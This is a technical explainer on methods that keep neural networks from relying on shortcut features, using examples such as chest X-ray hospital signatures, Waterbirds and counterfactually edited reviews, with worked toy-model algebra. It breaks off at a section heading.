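# Five ways to make a neural network ignore something: augmentation, counterfactual data, invariant risk minimization, architecture and explanation penalties

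## What it means for a network to ignore something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a classifier, engineers collect examples that people have labelled, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The labels give the right answer for each scan, but not which part of the scan the answer should rest on. If the sick patients' scans also differ from the healthy patients' scans in some way unrelated to lungs, the trained network will probably use that difference too.

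Researchers use several techniques to make a network ignore something. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs. Counterfactual data adds pairs of inputs that differ by one deliberate edit. Invariant risk minimization compares data from several sources. Architectural constraints make certain dependences impossible from the start, and explanation penalties penalize the network for sensitivity to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. All five aim for *invariance*, which means that the model's output stays the same when something irrelevant about the input changes. This definition is loose enough that a network can ignore something in one sense and still depend on it heavily in another.

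### The hospital inside the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of scans at Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's hospital network. They trained a neural network on pooled scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH and scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (guessing scores 0.5). The model reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

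A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The network could easily tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which looks different from site to site. But Zech and colleagues also divided NIH scans into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital.

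They then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, drawing sets of 10,000 patients from each and holding the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

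In this example, the signs of disease in the lungs are the *core feature*, the part of the input that the model is meant to use because its relation to the label holds everywhere. The hospital's fingerprint is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The term "shortcut" follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

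Nothing in the data marks a feature as intended or unintended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. If a clinic used the pneumonia network only at Mount Sinai and the NIH, and the pneumonia rates at the two sites did not change, the hospital would be good evidence for a diagnosis.

### Ties and temptations

Labels can leave a task underspecified in two ways, and the difference matters for any attempt at a cure.

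In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore separate the two classes by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing it on pictures like the original ones could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly.

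In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) called a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. They found that such predictors can behave very differently once in use, and gave examples from fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics. They distinguished this problem from cases where the training data and the setting where the model is used differ in structure.

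The X-rays look more like the latter. The hospital adds information that the lungs do not supply, so a network that uses both predicts better than one that uses the lungs alone, and training on the pooled scans favours the shortcut. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, choosing between them does not raise the training error, so a weak intervention may be enough, but removing a shortcut that lowers the error means working against the training objective throughout.

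That objective is usually the plainest one available. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on small groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Of 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way had an *average accuracy* of 97.3% on test pictures, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. Training accuracy did not reveal this problem, because the network had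 classified almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones.

Worst-group accuracy is the better measure of reliance on shortcuts, but it can only reveal failures in groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method with a slight lead on the original groups lost about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

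### An example with two numbers

A model small enough to solve by hand shows the same conflict. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input consists of two numbers:

r = y + noise  (core feature)

s = y + noise  (shortcut feature)

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1, so r and s are equally informative in the training data. The model computes a·r + b·s and classifies by its sign.

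Ordinary least-squares training requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, which gives a = b = 1/3. The sum r + s equals 2y plus noise of variance 2, so its sign matches y 92% of the time. If the shortcut reverses in a new setting, so that s = −y + noise, the label cancels out of r + s, leaving only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%.

A model that ignores s has the weights (1/2, 0). It is right 84% of the time, whether or not s reverses.

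So a model that ignores the shortcut does 8 points worse on familiar data. Because the shortcut's noise was independent of the noise in r, the shortcut carried real information about y, which the model no longer uses. The loss is therefore not a defect of the training method. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in text classifiers trained on product reviews. The models that had become insensitive to an irrelevant attribute did somewhat worse on familiar data and better on shifted data.

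Whether ignoring s is worth losing 8 points of accuracy depends on how often s will reverse. If it reverses in fewer than about 19% of cases, the model with weights (1/3, 1/3) still has the higher average accuracy. With 5% reversed, that model scores 90% on average and 50% on the worst group, while the model that ignores s scores 84% on both. Choosing between them requires deciding whether average or worst-group accuracy matters more.

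### Three meanings of "ignore"

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2020) notes that the word "invariance" covers several related but distinct phenomena, three of which matter here.

**Unchanged output under a known transformation.** Let G be a set of transformations, such as all rotations of an image, and let gx be the input x after transformation g. The model f is invariant when

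f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G and every x.

Lyle and colleagues require G to be a group, which roughly means that its transformations can be combined and undone. They also assume that these transformations don't change the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

**Unchanged output when one part of the input is altered.** Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. Veitch and colleagues call f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when

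f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This condition applies to single examples. It concerns what the network would have produced for the same patient if the film had carried a different token.

**A best predictor that is the same in every environment.** An *environment* is a labelled portion of the data, such as one hospital's scans, in which shortcut features relate to the label in their own way. Let Φ(x) be the summary of the input that the network computes before its final step, w. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask for a Φ such that a single w is optimal in every environment at once. For squared error and the other usual loss functions, this amounts to

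E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for each value h that they share.

Once you know the summary Φ(X), also knowing the hospital should not change your estimate of the label Y. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) writes this condition for classifiers as the independence of Y and the environment given Φ(X).

A model that gives the same output for every input satisfies the first two conditions, and it also satisfies the third if the average label is the same in every environment. Such a model is useless, so the three conditions only make sense if the model must also be accurate. A model can also satisfy some of the conditions and not others, as the two-number example shows.

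Whether invariance to a transformation makes a model ignore s depends on the transformation. Swapping r and s leaves the training distribution unchanged because the two features have identical statistics there, so the swap meets the assumption that Lyle and colleagues make. The model with weights (1/3, 1/3) is invariant to this swap, but raising s by 3 still raises its output by 1, so it fails the second condition badly. Invariance to flipping the sign of s would have forced b to zero in this linear model.

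Suppose s tracks y equally well in two hospitals. The weights (1/3, 1/3) are then optimal in both, so the third condition holds even though s is fully in use. The best weights differ, and so reveal the shortcut, only if the relationship between s and y reverses in the second hospital, where the best weights become (1/3, −1/3).

This happens with real scans. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks using the approach of several published COVID-19 detectors. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative scan shifted the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same size did, which is a failure of the second kind. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals, so a comparison of environments would have caught part of the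 problem. But differences in how patients were positioned correlated with COVID-19 status in both collections of data, so the comparison would have missed that shortcut.

A model can also pass the second condition and fail the third. The weights (1/2, 0) ignore s completely, but suppose the second hospital has a worse scanner, so that the noise in r has variance 3 there. The best weight on r is 1/(1 + noise variance), which is 1/2 at the first hospital and 1/4 at the second. The model then fails the third condition because the scanners differ, which has nothing to do with the shortcut. The two conditions agree when the relation between core feature and label is fixed, and *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) starts from this assumption.

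The second condition can be partly tested with ordinary data, without editing anything. Where the label causes the features, as in the two-number example, Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant model's output must be statistically independent of Z among examples with the same label. Anyone who records Z can check this. But *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that such independence places no bound on how far a model departs from counterfactual invariance, so confirming that a model ignores the token requires changing the token.

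### What a person has to supply

Each of the five methods needs information that the labels lack, and each needs it in its own form.

| Method | What a person supplies | For the chest X-rays | Meaning of "ignore" it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | A transformation that leaves the label correct | Copies of each scan with the token moved or replaced | Known transformation |
| Counterfactual data | Edited examples, with the right label for each version | The same scan with signs of pneumonia added or removed and all else intact | One part altered |
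| Invariant risk minimization | Environment labels | The name of the hospital for each scan | Same best predictor everywhere |
| Architectural constraints | A symmetry known in advance | The knowledge that a small shift of the whole image is irrelevant | Known transformation |
| Explanation penalties | Masks | An outline of the token on each scan | One part altered, for small changes |

A *mask* is an annotation on one example that marks which parts of the input are irrelevant. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that drawing masks by hand can be impractical, though software can produce them when the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise or appears systematically. Software could mask a metal token, for example, but neither masks nor edits can easily target the faint traces of the hospital in most of the rest of the image.

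Environment labels can be used without knowing what the shortcut looks like, and they are sometimes already available, since hospitals record where they took a scan. But the environments must differ in the right way, and the data can't be used to tell which differences are missing. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) notes that a set of environments can indicate that some invariance exists without identifying the transformation, whereas a person who names a transformation still has to establish that the invariance holds.

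## Data augmentation: changing the input and keeping the label

Data augmentation changes only the training examples, not the network or the training algorithm. Engineers choose transformations that should not affect the right answer, such as small rotations, crops or changes of brightness. They apply these to each training input and give every altered copy the label of the original. The software usually alters an image in a new random way each time it is used, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice.

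Data augmentation depends on the label staying correct, and even a simple transformation can make it wrong. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in four orientations, but left out the digit 9 because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6.

### What the altered copies do to the loss

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, worked out the effect for a kernel classifier, a model simple enough to analyse. It computes a fixed list of features φ(x) from the input and predicts with a weighted sum, w·φ(x). Let T(x) be the distribution of altered copies of x. The augmented loss is

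g(w) = (1/n) · Σ E[loss(w·φ(t), yᵢ)], with t drawn from T(xᵢ).

The only difference from ordinary training is the average over copies, E. If the alterations change the features only a little, a Taylor expansion around the average features ψ(x) = E[φ(t)] shows what that average does. Deviations from the average cancel, so to first order the loss is

(1/n) · Σ loss(w·ψ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Training on many copies of an input is therefore roughly the same as training on one example with each feature averaged over the copies. Averaging removes the information in any feature that varies at random from copy to copy.

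The second-order term is a penalty:

(1/2n) · Σ loss″ · Var(w·φ(t)), with the variance taken over the copies of xᵢ.

Here loss″ is the curvature of the loss at the average prediction. The penalty raises the loss whenever the model's output varies between copies of the same input. For linear and logistic regression, it does not depend on the labels. Because the penalty is finite, training will leave some variation if the feature that causes it improves the fit enough.

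In a deep network, the features change during training, so the expansion is only a guide. For squared error, though, a similar split is exact for any model. The average loss over copies equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) uses this split to calculate how much of a network's loss comes from inconsistency under rotation. On molecular tasks, five to ten random rotations were enough for a stable estimate. *Equivariance* means that the output transforms in step with the input, as when rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces on its atoms. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change.

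### Blurring a shortcut or breaking it

In the two-number example, the features are just r and s and the loss is squared error, so the expansion is exact. Suppose each copy keeps r and the label but adds fresh noise of variance v to s. The average features don't change, and the penalty is v·b². Minimising the sum gives

a = (1 + v)/(3 + 2v) and b = 1/(3 + 2v).

With v = 0 these are the old weights, 1/3 and 1/3. With v = 10 the weight on s falls to 0.04. It never reaches zero, however large v becomes, because a noisy s still carries some information about y.

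Now suppose each copy replaces s with a value drawn at random from the whole training set, regardless of the label. These draws average to zero, so the averaged features are (r, 0) and s no longer helps fit the label. The penalty is 2b², which pushes b all the way to zero.

| What the copies do to s | Weight on r | Weight on s | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy when s reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
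| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92% | 50% |
| Add noise of variance 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 91% | 67% |
| Add noise of variance 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 86% | 82% |
| Replace s with a random draw | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

To remove a shortcut completely, an augmentation has to break the shortcut's link with the label. On the chest X-rays, replacing each metal token with one from a randomly chosen hospital would do this for the token, but not for any other feature that identifies the hospital. Moving the token around the film would not be enough, because its design would still identify the hospital.

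### Asking the copies to agree

Augmentation asks every copy to match the label, and agreement between copies follows only indirectly. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, added a term that asks for agreement outright:

total loss = average loss over copies + λ · average of KL(p(y|t) ‖ p(y|t′)) over pairs of copies t and t′.

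The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Botev and colleagues set λ to 1.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images of 100 kinds of object, a network that saw one copy of each image at a time reached 74.1% accuracy. Showing the network 16 copies together raised accuracy to 75.0%, and adding the agreement term raised it to 75.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, accuracy was 78.2% with one copy, 79.3% with eight, and 80.1% with eight and the agreement term. The ImageNet results come from single training runs, but a second architecture also improved, from 81.3% to 81.9%.

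The gain of less than a point is modest, but a side experiment reveals more about how augmentation works. Botev and colleagues averaged the network's raw outputs for the eight copies and computed one loss from the result, instead of averaging the eight losses. Accuracy on single ImageNet pictures dropped to 69.6%. Only the average had to be right, so the individual copies could disagree. Adding the agreement term raised accuracy to 80.4%.

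Forcing too much agreement lowers accuracy. When Moskalev and colleagues increased the weight of a similar penalty until their network relied on nearly the same parts of a digit in every orientation, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9%. In a parallel experiment with sideways shifts, it fell from 96.2% to 93.1%. Their explanation is that a network can give two inputs the same output by reacting less to everything, and the networks they trained with the penalty were less sensitive to input changes of any kind. Botev and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when λ was very large.

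### How much data is an augmentation worth?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the benefit in units of extra data. They trained classifiers on different numbers of images from CINIC-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and fitted a curve f(x) = a·x^(−c) + b to the accuracy reached with x images. They fitted one curve for plain training and another for each augmentation. The *exchange rate* is then

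extra images = f_plain⁻¹(f_augmented(x)) − x.

In words, this is how many more images plain training needs to match the accuracy that the augmented model reaches with x images.

With 48,000 images, random left–right flips were equivalent to having 1.88 times as much data, random crops to 2.59 times, and the two together to 3.79 times. Upside-down flips were equivalent to only 1.25 times as much data. Blurring was equivalent to 0.76 times as much, or losing about a quarter of the images.

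The best augmentation also depended on the size of the dataset. A policy called TrivialAug, which picks at random from 14 kinds of alteration, gave large gains on small datasets when combined with flips and crops. These gains shrank fastest as more real images were added, because many of the altered pictures look unlike anything in the real data. Flips helped less on small datasets, but according to the fitted curve, they would still help with up to 350,000 images, though the experiment had only about 194,000 available.

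Augmentation seems to do more than teach invariance, since networks with exact invariance built in can still do worse than an augmented one. Geiping and colleagues tested three networks that give the same output for an image and its mirror image. One averaged its predictions over both versions, one converted every image to a standard orientation, and one had constrained filters. All three did better than an ordinary network trained without augmentation, but on small and medium datasets an ordinary network trained with random flips beat them. They caught up only as the number of images grew, which increased the benefit of built-in invariance and reduced that of augmentation.

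So augmentation must do something else too, and Geiping and colleagues argue that it regularises, which means it discourages the network from fitting the training set too closely. Random alterations kept the training steps noisy until late in training, when the noise would otherwise have faded. The resulting networks also sat in flatter regions of the loss, as measured by how far the weights could be pushed in a random direction before the loss reached 1. This distance was 11.4 without augmentation, 16.3 with random flips and crops, and 20.1 when TrivialAug was added to those. When the researchers froze four altered copies of each image and always showed them together, the distance with flips and crops was only 8.2, so the randomness matters and not just the extra copies.

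Another experiment separated the benefit of augmentation almost entirely from the invariance it teaches. Geiping and colleagues took ten photographs and made each class from rotations of one photograph. Rotating a photograph cannot produce its mirror image or a crop of it, but training with flips and crops still improved recognition of new rotations.

A rise in accuracy after augmentation is therefore poor evidence that a network now ignores what its designers intended. Tests on pictures degraded by blur and other corruptions support this. According to the fitted curves, no number of ordinary images could match training with blur or with TrivialAug on these tests. Left–right flips, which had nearly doubled the value of the data on familiar pictures, scored 0.63 on the degraded ones.

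### What later work adds

Geiping and colleagues used small photographs and networks that were standard by 2022. Later studies look at physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are often exact. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Without augmentation, networks trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data eventually stopped improving steadily with more computing power. In this setting, augmented repeats worked as well as new examples, since the loss with augmentation followed the same power law as in a single pass over the full data.

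Some datasets already contain the altered copies that augmentation would add. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), the networks' equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, even without deliberate augmentation. The effect was stronger in the middle of a channel than near its wall.

Other data have a preferred orientation, which may be informative. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) points out that augmentation discards this information. This is the same kind of loss as the 8-point drop in accuracy from ignoring s.

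*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared augmentation with exact invariance on a toy task. Points lie on a ring divided into n repeating petals, so a rotation by 1/n of a turn never changes the label. The invariant model ran a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. The augmented model did the same in training but was given only one copy at test time, and it failed to reach 80% accuracy in cases where the invariant model succeeded. When the augmented model also averaged over the copies at test time, the two models matched exactly.

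That result was almost inevitable, because they were then performing the same calculation. The failure with single copies is also weaker evidence against augmentation than it looks, because Adly's augmented model averaged outputs instead of losses. Averaging outputs greatly reduced accuracy in Botev and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

Adly is most confident in a finding about a wrong symmetry. A model that averaged over rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle did worse than one with no constraint. This seems to conflict with the result for rotated photographs, where irrelevant alterations helped. A likely reason is that a cropped photograph still belongs to its class, whereas rotating a point by the wrong angle can move it into a region with the opposite label.

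### How far the learned invariance reaches

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared a layer's response to an image with its response to a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled version. Their invariance score is 1 if the layer's spatial features stay perfectly aligned. In the deepest layer of a network trained on CIFAR-100, augmentation raised this score from 0.28 to 0.41. It also raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network had not simply discarded the information about position and angle.

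Part of the large gap between a score of 0.41 and 1 may come from the measure. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) found that the equivariance score of Lin and colleagues drops for some networks that are equivariant by design. Their own measure compares the pattern of similarities between examples before and after the transformation. Under certain assumptions it can rule out exact equivariance, but a perfect score does not prove that a network is equivariant. They too found that augmentation usually makes a network's internal responses more consistent but does not guarantee that the network respects the symmetry.

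Moskalev and colleagues found a sharper difference between accuracy and invariance. Their augmented network classified rotated digits with 94.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 94.6% of a network with rotation invariance built in. They then drew saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction, and rotated the maps back to a common orientation. The maps from different orientations had a similarity of 1.00 for the network with built-in invariance and 0.17 for the augmented network. The augmented network had in effect learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

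Those features stopped working together once the inputs changed. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even after a slight change. The built-in invariance and the invariance from the agreement penalty both held.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports contrary evidence from a two-layer network trained on 5,000 augmented digits. Its invariance error did not increase much on pure random noise, and the error shrank with more training data. That network was shallower than the five-layer one of Moskalev and colleagues, and it was trained with squared error, which pushes it to give the same numerical output for every copy. These differences may explain the disagreement, but neither experiment tests whether they do. Both experiments used very small networks,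 so they don't show how a large one would behave.

### Guarantees for many networks at once

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves a guarantee for ensembles, which average the predictions of many networks that start from different random weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and train on every transformed copy of every example, their mean prediction is exactly equivariant, even though the individual networks need not be. This holds for any input, however unlike the training data, both before and throughout training.

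Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that ensembles can learn equivariance without infinite width, and that random augmentation is enough. For invariance to rotation, their proof uses the fact that every network has a twin with suitably rotated weights, whose output on an image equals the first network's output on the rotated image. If the random starting weights have no preferred orientation, a network and its twin are equally likely. Training on randomly rotated data keeps them equally likely, so the average over all possible networks gives an image and its rotation the same output.

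The proof requires the starting weights to have this symmetry and the architecture to allow the twin to exist, which rules out lopsided filters. It also concerns the average over all possible networks, which nobody can compute.

Finite ensembles can be nearly invariant. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid is rotated by 90°. They then tested the networks on grids of large random numbers, quite unlike the training data. Across rotations, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy, while those of single networks varied by 82%.

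In another test, networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing classified digits in 16 orientations. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the upright digit in 15.24 orientations, compared with 12.77 for single networks. Nordenfors and Flinth used 1,000 small networks and four orientations. After training on digits, their ensemble gave consistent answers in 3.97 of the four orientations for digits and 3.89 for photographs of objects.

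*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, at infinite width, ensembles of ordinary networks trained with augmentation converge to networks with the symmetry built into their architecture. In experiments, the gap between the two narrowed as the ensembles grew.

This is a strong answer to the worry about unfamiliar inputs, but it requires training and running many networks, and the guarantee doesn't cover a single network deployed alone. Nordenfors and Flinth have since shown in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) that augmentation combined with regularisation can make the trained model itself equivariant.

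The ensemble theorems also assume that the transformations apply to every example, whatever its class, and that they form a group, so each can be undone. Painting over the metal token on an X-ray cannot be undone, so the theorems do not cover it.

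## Counterfactual data: minimal edits that change the label

To create counterfactual data, a person usually edits the part of an input that should affect the label, leaves the rest alone, and changes the label to match. The original and the edited version form a *counterfactual pair*. Data augmentation, by contrast, alters something irrelevant and keeps the label.

A counterfactual pair can differ in either an irrelevant feature or a core one. Suppose a model judges whether a restaurant review is positive. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", an example from Veitch and colleagues, keeps the label the same because the cuisine is irrelevant. Changing "tasty" to "bland" alters the core feature and flips the label. Someone making the first edit has to suspect that the model might react to the cuisine, while the second edit requires only an understanding of the task.

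### How people wrote the edits

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

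They did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Other workers edited the premise and kept the hypothesis.

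A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on new original reviews and 51.0% on edited ones, which is about chance. Adding the edited versions to its training data raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. Adding the same number of original reviews instead gave 85.1% and 54.3%.

The classifier trained on originals had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Nobody had told the workers that genre was a shortcut, and they had no reason to change these words. In the combined data, each word therefore appeared about equally often with both labels and stopped predicting sentiment.

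BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, depended less on such words. Trained only on original reviews, it still scored 82.2% on edited ones. Including edited reviews in the training data, without increasing its size, also raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar data, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews.

### Why nobody has to name the shortcut

The two-number example shows how this works. An editor moves the core feature r to the other class by subtracting 2y, leaves the shortcut s where it is, and changes the label to −y. Least squares depends only on the average products of the features and the label:

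| Average of | Original examples | Edited examples | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| r × label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s × label | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| r × s | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The averages of r² and s² are both 2, so the weights must satisfy

2a + 0·b = 1 and 0·a + 2b = 0,

which gives a = 1/2 and b = 0. Replacing s with random draws led to the same weights, but that required someone to find s and know how to replace it. Here the editor needs to know only r, and the same cancellation removes every other feature that the edit leaves alone. On the chest X-rays, an editor who could convincingly add or remove signs of pneumonia would break the link between hospital and label everywhere in the image at once.

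This works only if the edits leave s unchanged. If each edit also moves s halfway to the other class, the weights become 0.45 and 0.18, and the model still relies partly on the shortcut. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) raises the same concern about edits to chatbot answers and compensates by adding pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways.

### When the edits miss part of the core feature

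Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proved the general version of this result. Their model keeps the label y but replaces r and s with a vector of core features and a vector of shortcut features:

x_r given y ~ N(y·μ_r, σ_r²·I)

x_s given y ~ N(y·μ_s, σ_s²·I)

An edit shifts the core features by −2y·μ_r, the shift that makes the opposite label most likely, and leaves x_s unchanged. Among the original examples, the average of x_s times the label is μ_s, and among the edited ones it is −μ_s. The average products of core and shortcut features cancel in the same way. The equations for the two sets of weights therefore separate, and least squares gives

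w = (Σ_r⁻¹·μ_r, 0),

where Σ_r is the matrix of average products of the core features with one another. These are the weights that a model would learn if it saw only the core features.

The proof assumes that every edit changes all the core features. Suppose the editor changes one group of them, x_r1, but not a second group, x_r2. Then x_r2 stays the same while the label flips, just as the shortcut does. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two, so the weight on x_r2 also falls to zero.

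We can see the drawback by adding a second core feature to the running example, q = y + noise, with the same noise variance of 1.

| Training data | Weights on r, q and s | Familiar data | s becomes pure noise | s reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| With edits to r only | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| With edits to r and q | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

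Editing only r helps if the shortcut reverses, but does more harm than good if the shortcut merely stops being informative, because the model has also lost the use of q.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 concerns this second case. They test on data where the shortcut features are pure noise, and measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the output of the robust model with the weights above. All variances are 1, and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. Let c be the squared length of the part of μ_r that the edits cover, which ranges from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Training without edits gives an error of 1/6. According to the proposition, training with incomplete edits gives a larger error whenever c is below about 0.767.

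That threshold is too high, because the proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited core features. Including it gives an error of

(1 − c) / (2(1 + c)),

which exceeds 1/6 when c is below 1/2. The main conclusion survives: in this setting, edits that cover less than half of the core signal are worse than no edits.

### Tests across types of edit

Joshi and He then looked for the same effect in the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They used grammatical rules to sort the edits into types, such as insertions, word swaps and negations. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with the same model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on different types of edit.

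| Tested on | Trained on unedited data | Trained on insertions | Trained on word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 74.9% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Word swaps | 75.2% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| Changes of quantity | 74.4% | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| Negations | 69.3% | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Deletions | 65.8% | 69.8% | 61.8% |

Training on both kinds of edit helped most on tests of the same kind and usually hurt performance on others. Training on insertions did help on tests with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. A broader type of edit, replacing any short phrase, transferred better to other kinds.

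The largest drop, from 69.3% to 55.0% on negations, was measured on only 80 test examples. When Joshi and He repeated the comparison with different samples of training data, the figures were 66.8% and 57.8%, so the drop is probably real but smaller. It disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples, and both models scored 77.3%. The risk is greatest when one type of edit dominates a small dataset. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs, rose as the edits covered more types.

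The edits also strengthened two shortcuts already present in the data. In one, models treat negation as a sign of contradiction, because crowd workers who write contradictions tend to use words such as "not". The edits raised the share of hypotheses containing a negation that were contradictions. Models trained on the edited data scored 55.7% on MNLI examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data.

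The second shortcut is word overlap. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis also appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and the edits strengthened this pattern too. Joshi and He could not show that this made models worse, because both kinds of model already scored below 10% on sentence pairs designed to make the shortcut fail.

The linear model explains both failures. The cancellation removes features that don't change when the label flips. When a worker turns an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", the negation feature changes along with the label, so the cancellation doesn't remove it.

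### A mixed record

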